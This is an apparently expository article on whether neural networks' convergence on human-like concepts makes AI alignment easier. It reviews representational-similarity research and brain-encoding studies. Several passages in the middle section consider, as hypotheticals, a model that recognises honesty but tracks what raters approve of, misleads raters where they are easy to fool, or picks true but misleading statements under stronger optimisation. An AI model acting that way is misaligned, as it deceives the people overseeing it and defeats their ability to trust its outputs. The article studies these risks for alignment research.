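# Shared concepts between neural networks and humans as a reason for optimism about AI alignment

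## The argument from shared concepts to easier alignment

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system act as its developers intend. Some researchers are hopeful about it because capable neural networks seem to sort the world into many of the categories that people use. If a network already has something close to the human concept "honest", developers can try to make the system's behaviour depend on that concept instead of having to build it from nothing. Critics answer that a network can have the concept and still act on something else, and that a nearly right concept may not be good enough once the system is very powerful.

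The phrase "as its developers intend" reflects a choice about whose intentions or values count. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines misalignment as a propensity to use capabilities in ways that conflict with "human intentions, values, or norms", and adds that these humans may be developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. The optimistic argument is mostly about human values in the broad sense. Honesty is a small part of those values and a convenient example, since people agree on the clear cases and developers try to train it.

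### What a network represents

A neural network is a program made of simple units, called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron combines numbers from the layer before and passes a new number on. The strength of each connection is called a weight. During training, when the network makes a mistake, an algorithm changes the weights slightly to make the mistake smaller. Nobody writes down what the network should look for. Bengio and colleagues describe an image network whose early layers might learn to detect edges and simple shapes, which deeper layers combine into faces or objects.

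When a trained network processes a sentence, each neuron in a given layer takes a value called its activation. The list of these activations is the network's representation of the sentence. Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) describes the usual way to picture this list, as a vector, or arrow, in a space with one dimension per neuron. Two inputs count as similar when their arrows point in similar directions. The arrow for "dog" is fairly close to those for "pet" and "furry" and further from the one for "molasses".

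Modern layers have thousands of neurons, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose a frank confession produces the activations (3, 1) and a lie produces (−1, 0.5), and that over many examples honest statements fall further along the direction (0.6, 0.8) than dishonest ones. Projecting a representation onto that direction means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. The confession scores 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6, and the lie scores 0.6 × (−1) + 0.8 × 0.5 = −0.2. The projection is therefore a rough measure of honesty. Adding a multiple of (0.6, 0.8) to the activations in the middle of a computation may also make the output more honest.

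A concept is a category or quantity that a person or network uses to group cases and draw inferences. In a network, it takes the form of a direction or region in the space of activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of networks, counts something as a feature for a concept only if its activation predicts the concept's presence and interfering with it changes the related behaviour. Without the second test, a feature that seems to represent honesty might be tracking something that merely accompanies it, such as a formal tone.

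Barez and colleagues treat straight directions as a useful approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others, where networks store information in curved or interacting structures. Researchers have found a direction that makes a model refuse requests more or less often, but the model may also represent refusal in other ways. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) adds that such claims are well defined only relative to a particular model, a location inside it, a definition of the feature and a dataset, so "the network has the concept of honesty" is shorthand for a more specific claim.

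A system's ontology is the set of concepts it uses to model the world. A network's ontology could be orderly and still differ from the human one. Barez and colleagues define "concept" to include units of information for which people have no word, and they note that most research looks at concepts humans can readily understand. Reports that networks use human categories should therefore be read with some caution, because researchers find the categories they can recognise and may miss others.

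### Where the concepts come from

Developers train systems such as ChatGPT and Claude in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the network learns to predict what comes next in an enormous amount of text. Much of that text is about people, and predicting it well requires some model of them. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story completed by a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that had only been pretrained. Linda wants her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job and does not know that he wants the same job. To continue the story sensibly, the network has to keep track of what Linda believes, what David wants and what he is hiding. A network that could not distinguish openness from concealment would predict such passages badly.

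Next, in post-training, developers train the raw predictor to behave like an assistant. They give it examples of good answers, or reward the outputs that people or automatic checks rate well and penalise the rest. The ratings are a measurable proxy for what the developers want. A rater can reward an answer for looking honest, which is nearly the same as rewarding it for being honest, but the difference causes much of the trouble.

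Most of the network's concepts seem to survive post-training. Marks and colleagues cite work with sparse autoencoders, tools that break a network's activations into separate features. An autoencoder fitted to a pretrained network typically still works on that network after post-training, which suggests that post-training uses concepts the network already has.

The argument gained ground when language models did. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026), leading researchers were still debating in 2019 whether anyone could ever get an AI to understand human values. The dominant method then was trial and error in simulated environments. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, for example, mastered Go by playing millions of games against itself, and it was hard to see how anyone would teach a system like that what "honest" means. A model pretrained on human writing, by contrast,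 has to deal with the word from the start of its training.

### Five premises

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, set out an early version of the argument in *Alignment By Default* (2020). In full it has five premises:

1. Capable neural networks, trained separately, converge on similar representations.
2. These representations resemble human concepts.
3. What humans value, honesty included, is among the shared concepts.
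4. Training can make a model's behaviour depend on that concept.
5. The dependence holds as systems grow stronger and optimise harder.

The case for any single model does not strictly require convergence among networks, but a general reason for optimism does. Without convergence, a company could have a network that has a good concept of honesty and acts on it even under pressure, then find that next year's network, with a different design and different data, has different concepts. The first network's success would give the company no grounds for expecting another good model. This is why the Platonic representation hypothesis attracts so much interest. *Position: The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) gave that name to the idea that networks are converging on one shared model of reality.

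Now suppose that all networks have the same concepts as one another but share few human concepts besides honesty. Such a model tells the truth about trees and prices. But much of its planning uses quantities that no human language has words for, and its trainers cannot say what would count as misleading someone about those quantities. Honesty depends on whether what a speaker conveys matches the facts, so it is of limited use without a common vocabulary for describing the facts. *Convergence of abstractions*, a research note from the group Dovetail, makes the same point about values in general: people hold their values in terms of human abstractions, so an AI that is to optimise for those values probably needs sufficiently precise versions of the same abstractions.

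A network might also share concepts such as "tree" and "promise" with people but lack "honest", and have a similar concept instead, such as "statement that listeners accept". The two concepts mostly agree on everyday examples, so training on those examples would firmly attach the model's behaviour to the wrong one. Wentworth thought this unlikely because he saw human values as part of a natural abstraction, a summary that many kinds of learner would find useful. He has argued about this at length with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk.

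A model could also have the concept without its own behavior depending on it, a problem described by the old phrase "the genie knows but doesn't care." For example, it might sort honest statements from dishonest ones as well as any judge, and use that ability to predict what characters in a story will say. Its own answers would still track what raters approve of, and would mislead raters where they are easy to fool.

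Wentworth saw a possible way around this difficulty. Human feedback only ever describes a proxy for human values, but if pretraining has already given the network a simple, usable concept of those values, relying on that concept may be the easiest way to score well, and training may settle on it. The feedback would have to be good enough to single out the concept, but noisy enough that the network does not learn exactly how the raters go wrong and exploit their errors. Wentworth conceded that there may be no level of feedback quality that meets both conditions.

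The remaining case is a model that is honest in every test its developers run. Its successor can search through far more possible statements, including true ones chosen to leave the listener believing something false. If the learned concept of "honest" counts some of these as honest, and they help the system reach some other goal, a stronger search will find them. The concept is the same as before, but the system now reaches cases where the concept was always slightly wrong. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares raise a version of this worry in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine a superintelligence that cares about everything good except novelty. They do not think anyone would build such a thing, but they argue that even a mind this close to a human one would probably cause a catastrophe once it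 could get exactly what it wanted without giving people a say.

Two years before ChatGPT, Wentworth guessed there was perhaps a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction would end up with a simple embedding of human values, meaning that some identifiable part or direction of the network corresponds to them. Given that, Wentworth put the chance that further training would produce an aligned system by this route at 10–20%. Multiplying the two gives 7–14%, and Wentworth's overall figure was about 10% in the short term and maybe half that in the long term. Wentworth was an early optimist, but had more doubt about whether a system would act on a concept of human values than about whether it would have one.

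### By default, or only easier

Optimists draw two conclusions from these premises. The strong one is that alignment happens by default, so developers who continue roughly as they are will end up with AI that acts as intended. The weak one is that alignment is easier than it would be if networks' concepts were unlike human ones.

The strong conclusion needs all five premises, each close to full strength. Adrià Garriga-Alonso comes closest to asserting that conclusion. *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* (2025) argues that models learn what is good and bad in pretraining, that later training quickly pushes them towards the good, and that present tools will probably be enough. Garriga-Alonso opens the essay by claiming only to be "fairly convinced". According to *Transformer*, Garriga-Alonso quit a job in AI safety because there was "no point" in more speculative alignment work.

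Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, does not go that far. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), he reports that simple changes to training had made models behave much better over the previous year, and says he is more optimistic than he has ever been. But he describes the work as still "on easy mode", because people could read and understand what the models produced. In terms of the five premises, his evidence is about whether training can shape behaviour, but he worries about whether the result will last as systems grow stronger.

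The weak conclusion requires only that shared concepts improve the odds at some step without worsening them at another. Even if training never tied a model's behaviour to its concept of honesty, developers could still monitor a recognisable honesty direction in the network. *Convergence of abstractions* counts this kind of translation between a network's concepts and human ones among the main reasons to study the subject. In *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a further reason by comparing AI training with evolution. Natural selection could not aim human motives directly at genetic fitness, because until quite recently no human had the concept. A language model acquires the concept of honesty early, so it is available while training is still shaping the model's behaviour. Carlsmith thinks this makes human-like motives more likely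 but not guaranteed.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept the weak conclusion but think it makes little difference. In another part of the supplement, *If AIs are trained on human data*, they consider whether such training makes an AI more likely to care about the things people have concepts for, and answer, "Yes, but this doesn't help much." They give the example of monkeys at typewriters, which are astronomically more likely to produce the first act of *Hamlet* with its typos corrected than the collected works of Shakespeare, but will still never do so. In their view, a tangle of machinery drives an AI, human concepts may get caught up in it somewhere, and caring in exactly the right way is a narrow target.

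Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much shared concepts raise the chance of alignment. A thousandfold improvement turns one chance in a billion into one in a million, but one in two thousand into one in two. Which case is closer to the truth depends on how exactly the AI's concepts must match human ones, which depends on what people want the AI to do. Carlsmith accepts that extreme optimisation for slightly wrong long-term values would leave a world roughly worthless by human standards, but he denies that anyone has to build a system that optimises in this way. He argues that an AI that follows instructions and turns down opportunities to seize power can be safe even with a somewhat odd concept of honesty, provided the oddities do not lead to disaster in the situations it actually meets.

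## Whether separately trained networks come to represent things alike

Two networks rarely match neuron for neuron. Their layers may differ in size, and even when the sizes agree, the seventh neuron of one doesn't particularly correspond to the seventh of the other. Researchers therefore compare how the networks relate inputs to one another. If one network places "dog" near "wolf" and far from "molasses", they check whether the other does too. Representational convergence is the tendency of separately trained networks to treat the same inputs as similar or different.

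Almost everyone who has looked for similarities in how separately trained networks represent things has found some. Researchers disagree about how fine-grained the similarities are and whether they increase as networks improve, and the answers depend heavily on how they measure similarity.

### Keeping score

The mutual nearest-neighbour score measures how much two networks' nearest neighbours for the same input overlap. Suppose one network's three nearest neighbours for "dog" are "wolf", "cat" and "fox", and another's are "wolf", "fox" and "kennel". Two of the three match, so the score for "dog" is 2/3. The networks' overall score is the average over all inputs.

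Some overlap occurs by chance. If each network's k neighbours for an input were drawn at random from the other n − 1 inputs, each neighbour in one network would have a probability of k/(n − 1) of also being a neighbour in the other, so that is the expected score. With ten inputs and k = 3, the expected score is 1/3, so a score of 2/3 is only twice the chance level. With 1,024 inputs and k = 10, the chance level is about 0.01.

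The two networks can take different kinds of input. Researchers can give photographs to a vision model and their captions to a language model, then check whether each photograph's nearest neighbors in the vision model correspond to its caption's nearest neighbors in the language model.

The other common measure is centred kernel alignment, or CKA. For each network, make a table with one row and one column per input. Each cell holds the inner product of two representations: multiply the matching activations and add up the results. Then centre the table by shifting its entries so that every row and column averages zero. If A and B are the centred tables of the two networks,

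CKA = ⟨A, B⟩ / (‖A‖ × ‖B‖)

where ⟨A, B⟩ means multiplying matching cells and adding, and ‖A‖ is the square root of ⟨A, A⟩. CKA is 1 if one table is a multiple of the other and near 0 if they have nothing in common. Rotating a network's whole space of activations, or stretching it evenly in all directions, makes no difference.

The two measures can disagree. For example, suppose two tiny networks represent each of four inputs by a single number, the first as 0, 1, 3 and 6, and the second as 0, 1, 3 and 100. Every input has the same nearest neighbour in both networks, so the neighbour score at k = 1 is 1, the maximum. CKA is only about 0.80, because it also depends on how far apart the inputs are, and the second network puts the last input much further from the others.

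Finding a formula that converts one network's activations into another's is not enough to show that the two networks represent things alike, because a flexible enough formula always exists. With 1,000 inputs and 4,000 neurons, a linear map can turn almost any set of representations into any other exactly, whatever the networks have learned. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) makes this point and argues that nobody can judge whether networks converge until they have specified what counts as the same.

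### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, ran the test at the centre of most later debate. They gave 1,024 images from Wikipedia to vision models and the images' captions to language models, then measured how many of each item's ten nearest neighbours the two models shared. For each pair of models, they kept the best score over all combinations of layers. Language models that predicted text better shared more neighbours with the vision models, even when the language models had been trained only on text and the vision models only on images.

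Huh and colleagues also compared 78 vision models with one another. The ones that did well on a broad set of visual tasks had similar representations, while the weak ones differed from the strong ones and from each other. From these results and a survey of older work, they concluded that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of things. Images and captions are like those shadows, and a good enough learner of either would work out what the world behind them is like.

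Researchers have proposed three reasons why separately trained networks might come to represent things alike. First, general tasks have few solutions. A network that only has to tell cats from dogs can rely on the shape of the ears, the nose, or whether there is a sofa in the picture. If it also has to judge distance, name breeds and predict what happens next, most of these shortcuts stop working, and the representations that still work are more alike. Second, a small network may be unable to express the best representation and end up with any of several poor approximations, while two large networks can both reach the best one. Third, training seems to favour simple solutions. Without this, two huge networks could give the same answers in quite different and needlessly complicated ways.

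There is also a mathematical argument, for an idealised world. The world is a series of separate events, and each event produces exactly one image and exactly one sentence, which nothing else produces. A learner gets pairs of images and has to judge whether they occurred close together in time or whether someone drew them at random. The best it can do is to make the inner product of two representations equal, up to a constant, to

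log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

which compares how often a and b occur together with how often they would by coincidence. If rain and umbrellas turn up together four times as often as coincidence predicts, the value is log 4, or about 1.39. A second learner, which gets only sentences, faces the same problem. Because images and sentences correspond one to one, the probabilities are the same, and so both learners end up with the same table of similarities.

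Real images and sentences don't carry exactly the same information. Huh and colleagues give the example of "I believe in the freedom of speech", which is hard to convey in a photograph. Honesty is hard to photograph too. Huh and colleagues suggest that the information shared by two kinds of data limits how closely networks trained on them can agree. Consistent with this, the agreement score rose when captions were longer and more detailed.

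Later work has extended the mathematics but still relies on idealised assumptions. In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) prove that networks trained on different kinds of data learn the same representation up to a rotation. JEPAs are networks that learn by predicting the representation of one view of something from another view of it. The theorem assumes that the same pairs of world states count as views of one another in every kind of data, and that the best solution is unique apart from rotation. A note published the following month, *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous* (2026), disputes one of the proofs. In any case, a theorem of this type shows that convergence is possible in principle, but its assumptions are so strong that the case for convergence in actual networks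 has to rest on measurement.

The alignment score between language and vision models rose with the models' ability but reached only 0.16, meaning that on average they shared fewer than two of the ten nearest neighbours. This is about sixteen times the chance level but far below the maximum of 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap was noise or a large real difference.

### How much of the agreement is an artefact

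Large networks can score higher on similarity simply because they are large, which weakens the evidence. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two ways this happens.

The first has to do with width, the number of neurons in a layer. Two networks that produce pure noise should have a CKA of zero, but they score higher when a layer has many more neurons than there are inputs. The random representations of different inputs are then almost at right angles to one another. Each network's table has large numbers on the diagonal, where each input is compared with itself, and numbers close to zero elsewhere, so the two tables look alike even though neither contains any information. Gröger and colleagues show that this chance level grows roughly in proportion to the number of neurons divided by the number of inputs. In the image-caption test that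 ratio went as high as 8. The neighbour score is hardly affected, since its chance level, k/(n − 1), doesn't depend on width.

Researchers usually report the best match between any layer of one network and any layer of the other. Deeper networks tend to get higher scores by chance under this method, because they have more pairs of layers to compare. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs, and two 48-layer networks have 2,304.

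To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched their images, and repeated the procedure, including the search for the best pair of layers. They did this hundreds of times to see what scores arise by chance. They then set a threshold that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceeded, and rescaled the real score so that the threshold became 0 and perfect agreement stayed 1. For example, a raw score of 0.30 with a threshold of 0.20 becomes (0.30 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.125.

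Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between CKA and the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the neighbour score stayed near 0.85. They therefore proposed a narrower hypothesis, named after Aristotle, that networks converge on which inputs they represent as close together. They found little evidence that networks converge on the overall geometry.

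### Larger comparison sets

The neighbour score can overstate agreement when the set of images is small. Among 1,024 Wikipedia images there may be only a handful of cars, so a vision model and a language model will both pick those few as neighbours of any car. With millions of images, the vision model can pick cars photographed from the same angle while the language model picks captions about the same make, so their neighbours may differ.

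Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Back into Plato's Cave* by adding more items from which neighbours could be chosen. A vision model, DINOv2, and a language model, OpenLLaMA, scored 0.135 on the original 1,024 items with k = 10. With 15 million items, the score was 0.008, or less than one shared neighbour in a hundred. With k = 1, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. Pairs of models that take the same kind of input, such as two language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 after the same increase in items.

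When Koepke and colleagues always counted the nearest 1% of the collection as neighbours, the score between vision and language stayed stable as the collection grew. The original test, by Huh and colleagues, also counted about 1%, ten out of 1,024. So the agreement they found is real, but it is about broad neighbourhoods.

Poor captions could still be the cause, because a language model can't place a car by its angle if the caption doesn't mention it. Koepke and colleagues therefore generated captions of up to 500 words for images in ImageNet, a standard collection sorted into 1,000 classes. Agreement improved as captions got longer, then stopped improving at 100 to 250 words. Measured by CKA, agreement between vision and language models then reached 83–92% of the agreement between two vision models. It reached only 51–58% by representational similarity analysis, a stricter measure. *Scale,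 Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this analysis summarises agreement across all the pairwise dissimilarities.

Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model share coarse categories but arrange the details differently. That may be slightly too simple, because some of the fine detail evidently is shared. When the researchers compared images only with others of the same ImageNet class, agreement was 77–85% of the level between two vision models, a higher percentage than for the full ordering.

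They also checked whether agreement had kept rising with ability. They scored 55 language models, including recent ones, and fitted a trend line to the models from the 2024 study. On four tests of reasoning and knowledge, the line predicted the newer models' agreement less accurately than guessing their average for every model would have. On two older measures, closer to plain text prediction, the trend partly continued.

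Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, replied in November that the Wikipedia captions had obscured the trend. They tested 21 language models on several sets of captioned images. With Wikipedia's short and noisy captions, the correlation between a model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and its agreement with a vision model was 0.46. With careful human descriptions it was 0.66, and it was still 0.59 after they cut those descriptions to a tenth of their length. The quality of the captions seems to matter more than their length. Agreement did not correlate significantly with performance on mathematical word problems, which makes sense if agreement reflects knowledge of what things are like.

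This is decent evidence that the trend has not ended, but only for coarse agreement, since Herbst and colleagues again used 1,024 items and ten neighbours. With good captions, the best pairs of separately trained vision and language models scored just above 0.3. That is higher than CLIP, which was trained on matched images and captions, but well below the roughly 0.5 that two models of the same kind reach.

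### Relations and distances

If networks agree on neighbours but not on overall geometry, the reason could be that comparing neighbours covers only nearby items or that it ignores distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate these explanations with a measure that covers the whole collection but ignores distances. The measure uses the minimum spanning tree, which is the set of links with the smallest total length that connects every item to every other, directly or through other items. The score is the share of links that two networks' trees have in common.

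All 204 pairs of vision and language models agreed on these links more than chance would explain, and agreement generally grew with size, much as it did for neighbours. You and colleagues then gave each shared link or neighbour less credit the more the two networks differed on its length. The credit is

exp(−|log(a/b)| / τ)

where a and b are the two distances, put on a common scale, and τ sets the tolerance. For distances that differ by 10%, the credit is 0.91 at τ = 1, 0.39 at τ = 0.1 and practically nothing at τ = 0.01. On average the neighbour score kept 86%, 39% and 6% of its value at those settings, and the tree score did about the same. The growth with size also faded as the tolerance shrank. They conclude that relations converge, locally and globally, while distances converge much less.

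The percentages are roughly what one would expect if the two networks' distances typically differed by 10 or 20%. This may be a larger difference than it sounds, because distances between neighbours may not vary much more than that.

In October, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) revisited this whole series of studies in *From Plato to Aristotle*, and they doubt the global half of that conclusion. Every minimum spanning tree links each item to its nearest neighbour, and in the models they examined, these links made up about 88% of the links that two trees shared. The tree score therefore mostly repeats the neighbour score with k = 1. Some of the remaining links also matched more than chance would explain, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that these matches increase with size.

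They also explain part of the collapse that Koepke and colleagues reported. Ten neighbours are the nearest 4% of 256 images but the nearest 0.06% of 16,384, so comparing a fixed number of neighbours is a stricter test in a larger collection. In their own test, vision-language scores fell from 0.091 to 0.0085 over that range. Doubling the collection cut the score by about a third for vision-language pairs and by about 14% for pairs of vision models, but made almost no difference for copies of one language model trained from different random starting points. So the stricter test does separate networks that agree in detail from those that don't. On this point, Shi and colleagues and Koepke and colleagues agree more than their titles suggest.

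The correction for chance performs less well. Shi and colleagues measured how closely CKA followed language-model size in four families of models, before and after applying the correction to the best pair of layers. On their scale, 1 means that CKA rises with every increase in model size, and −1 means that it falls with every increase.

| Model family | Trend in raw CKA | Trend after correction |
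|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The chance level of CKA is highest for layers that spread their activations over many dimensions. Searching for the best pair of layers in shuffled data tends to find these layers, even if the real agreement is between other layers. If the chance level of these layers grows faster from one model to the next than the real score does, the correction removes the trend. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layers in advance, at the middle or the end of each network, the corrected trend kept its direction in all four families.

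So the correction itself may have removed the CKA trend, whose disappearance led Gröger and colleagues to give up on global convergence. This doesn't prove that global convergence occurs. The test included only three sizes each of LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA, too few to establish a trend. The results also depended on seemingly minor choices. When Shi and colleagues stopped clipping extreme activations, the BLOOMZ trend at middle depth changed from strongly positive to strongly negative, both for CKA and for neighbours. They consider global convergence an open question, which seems right.

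There are also reasons to expect networks to differ less in which things they place close together than in how close they place them. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, suggest that networks learn which attributes each thing has and represent it approximately as a sum of those attributes. Wolves and dogs are both furry, four-legged animals, so any competent network places them close together. How close depends on how much weight the network gives to each attribute, such as tameness, and that varies with its design and training. In support of this, Bangachev and colleagues found that features extracted with sparse autoencoders often match across models more closely than the raw activations do.

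### Networks that learn from the same kind of data

Comparing vision models with language models is a severe test. A company that replaces one language model with another needs only those two models to represent things alike, and the evidence for that is much stronger.

Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, compared 23 language models from five families on 1,456 common English words. They used a version of CKA, a measure of similarity between representations, whose chance level is zero at any network width. It averaged 0.76 between the late layers of models from different families, or 0.88 after clipping extreme activations. They also compared how the models use their representations, by finding for each word the direction in activation space that most increases a model's tendency to produce it. The pattern of these directions agreed across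 models at 0.78, compared with 0.002 when they shuffled the words. Agreement increased with model size up to about a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and then levelled off.

This plateau is mild evidence against the Platonic hypothesis, which predicts that models will keep converging on one endpoint, but it may be good enough for alignment. Leading models have far more than a billion parameters, so if the plateau holds, the next leading model should resemble the current one about as much as the current one resembles its competitors.

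The evidence for agreement also goes beyond summary scores. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) translated text representations between models without matched examples. In *Plato's Key*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) got language models to use each other's representations of facts after little more than rotating them. Models with different architectures can agree too. *Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (2026) reports high neighbour scores between transformers, the usual design for language models, and state-space models, which process text differently.

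All these networks learned from heavily overlapping collections of text, mostly from the internet, and might agree because they absorbed the same habits of word use. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) found some evidence for this in four language models. Three of them reliably grouped words that belong to the same topic, but only one reliably grouped true synonyms that look different on the surface. Words on the same topic tend to occur together, while recognising such synonyms takes some grasp of meaning. The paper covers only four models and leaves the question open.

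Word frequency also seems to matter. Bangachev and colleagues found that language models agree more with text-embedding models, which turn passages into representations for tasks such as search, on common words than on rare ones. Their results suggest that the noise in a word's representation shrinks with the square root of the word's frequency, so a word that is a hundred times rarer would have a representation about ten times noisier. "Honest" is a common word, but words for subtler ideas about what people owe one another may be rarer and so have noisier representations.

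*Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* (2026) breaks down the similarity judgements of 162 vision models into separate dimensions and counts how often each dimension recurs. The widely shared dimensions were easier to interpret and related more to what an object is than to its colour or texture. But differences in size, training data, objective and performance did not explain which dimensions became universal. This fits poorly with the explanation by size and number of tasks, which predicts that larger and more capable models have more in common.

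### Whether coarse agreement is enough

Given images and their captions, capable vision and language models agree far more than chance would predict on which items are among the nearest 1% or so to a given item. They agree much less on which items are closest of all, and even less on exact distances. Language models agree with one another in considerably more detail, at least for common words and descriptions of ordinary scenes. Whether any of this agreement keeps increasing as models become more capable depends on the data and the measure.

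An optimist can reasonably say that agreement on broad distinctions is enough for the alignment argument. To carry over a method for detecting lies from one language model to the next, developers need both models to separate honest statements from deceptive ones, which is a broad distinction. They don't need the models to agree with a vision system about the angle of a car. Language models also seem to share fine distinctions. Koepke and colleagues found that six of them, from different families, ordered descriptions of images within a single class almost identically, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98.

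High overall agreement between two networks is weak evidence that they represent any particular concept alike. In the ImageNet comparison, three directions in the space of activations accounted for 80% of the weight in CKA. If honesty accounts for only a small part of the variation, two networks could therefore score very well by representing animals, vehicles and buildings similarly while representing honesty completely differently. Photographs and lists of common words also don't test how networks represent honesty. A direct test would compare how networks arrange confessions, white lies, tactful omissions and true but misleading statements.

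The optimist also gives too little weight to the comparison with vision, which helps to show why networks agree. If a network trained on pixels and one trained on text represent things alike, the reason is probably something in the world that both kinds of data reflect, and future networks should learn it too. If only networks trained on similar data agree in detail, the agreement may last only as long as the data stay similar. A later model that learns mostly from trial and error, or from text written by other models, might then organize its concepts differently.

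The importance of small differences between two networks' versions of a concept depends on how developers use it. Suppose two networks rank 10,000 statements by how candid they are. Both put the same 100 statements at the top, but in a different order. The difference hardly matters for catching blatant lies, which are far down both lists. But it can matter for a system that searches for the highest-scoring statement, because one of the networks may have ranked a carefully worded half-truth first.

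## Whether networks share concepts with people

Networks could share concepts with one another without sharing them with people. Developers train most language models on overlapping text, using the same basic design and similar algorithms. If these methods tend to produce a category that no human uses, many networks will learn it, and comparing them with one another will only make the category look well founded.

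Neural networks could agree with each other without sharing human concepts. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) found that a standard image classifier represented lizards as close to some plants and fruits with similar colours, textures and backgrounds. Another classifier trained on the same photographs could easily do the same, in which case the two would agree about lizards but both be wrong by human standards.

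Language models are more likely to share human concepts because they learn from text that people wrote using human categories. But a network only has to predict that text, and it may do so by grouping things differently than people do. Researchers therefore compare networks with people directly, either by trying to predict a person's brain activity from a network's activations or by asking people and networks the same questions about which things are alike.

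### Predicting brain activity

When nerve cells in part of the brain become active, more blood flows there over the next few seconds. Functional MRI (fMRI) measures this change in thousands of small blocks of tissue called voxels. In *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding*, Oota, Rowtula and colleagues (2026) used fMRI recordings of nine people listening to stories from the Moth Radio Hour, a storytelling programme. They ran the transcripts through language models and collected the activations for each word, with up to 20 earlier words as context. For each voxel, they then fitted weights to predict its activity from one layer's activations.

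If X is a table of activations with one row per moment, and Y is a table of the recordings, their method (ridge regression) finds the weights W that minimise

‖Y − XW‖² + λ‖W‖²

The first term is the total squared error. The second penalises large weights, which makes the fit less likely to rely on chance patterns in the data, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

A good fit to the training data means little when there are thousands of weights to adjust, so Oota and colleagues fitted the weights on 3,737 moments and tested them on 291 others. They scored each model by the correlation between predicted and actual brain activity. Because the recordings are noisy, even a perfect model could not reach 1, so they estimated a ceiling from how well other people's brain responses predict the same recording and divided each correlation by it. A correlation of 0.16 under a ceiling of 0.32 gives a normalised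 score of 0.5. Researchers call such results brain scores.

The largest comparison so far suggests that better models are more like brains. *Alignment between Brains and AI* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared 630 networks with fMRI recordings of people looking at photographs. The 594 vision models processed the photographs, and the 36 language models processed their captions. The correlation between performance on standard tests and similarity to the brain recordings was 0.89 among the language models and 0.53 among the vision models. In the few models followed through training, similarity to the brain increased before performance did.

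The figure of 0.89 means that language models with higher test scores also tend to have higher brain similarity. This could be true even if all the models were quite unlike a brain. Shen and colleagues measured similarity with CKA instead of regression. Stronger language models tend to be wider, which raises the CKA score expected by chance, so part of the trend may be an artefact of size.

Oota and colleagues found that the improvement stops by about 3 billion parameters. In three families of language models, models of that size predicted brain activity as well as those with 7 to 14 billion. In the Qwen2.5 family, the 3-billion and 14-billion models had the same average score, while the 1.5-billion model scored 0.07 lower. These results partly agree with those of Shen and colleagues, who also describe diminishing returns, although a curve that flattens fitted their language models only slightly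 better than a straight line.

*Brain-Language Model Alignment*, a 2025 review of 25 fMRI studies by López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, reports a similar disagreement. Several of the studies found that larger models match brains better. But when Lin and colleagues compared trained models with untrained ones of the same dimensions, the advantage of size shrank or reversed. Hosseini and colleagues found that models trained on 100 million words, roughly what a child might hear, matched brains nearly as well as models trained on billions.

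Brain scores level off early but do not fall in models of up to 14 billion parameters. This is somewhat reassuring, because the scores might be expected to fall if networks became less human as they grew more capable. But the scores may level off because they measure only something simple that small models already have. Oota and colleagues also compressed their models by storing the weights less precisely or deleting some of them. This damaged the models' handling of grammar, word forms and the links between sentences, yet in most cases hardly changed their brain scores.

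*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) trained versions of BERT, an older language model, to match brain recordings less well, and compared them with versions trained to keep the match. The mismatched versions had significantly lower brain scores for six participants, though both kinds were equally good at predicting words. The mismatched versions also did substantially worse on a wide range of other language tasks. Together with the compression results, this suggests that whatever produces a high brain score helps with language, but that a model can lose a good deal of linguistic skill without losing its score.

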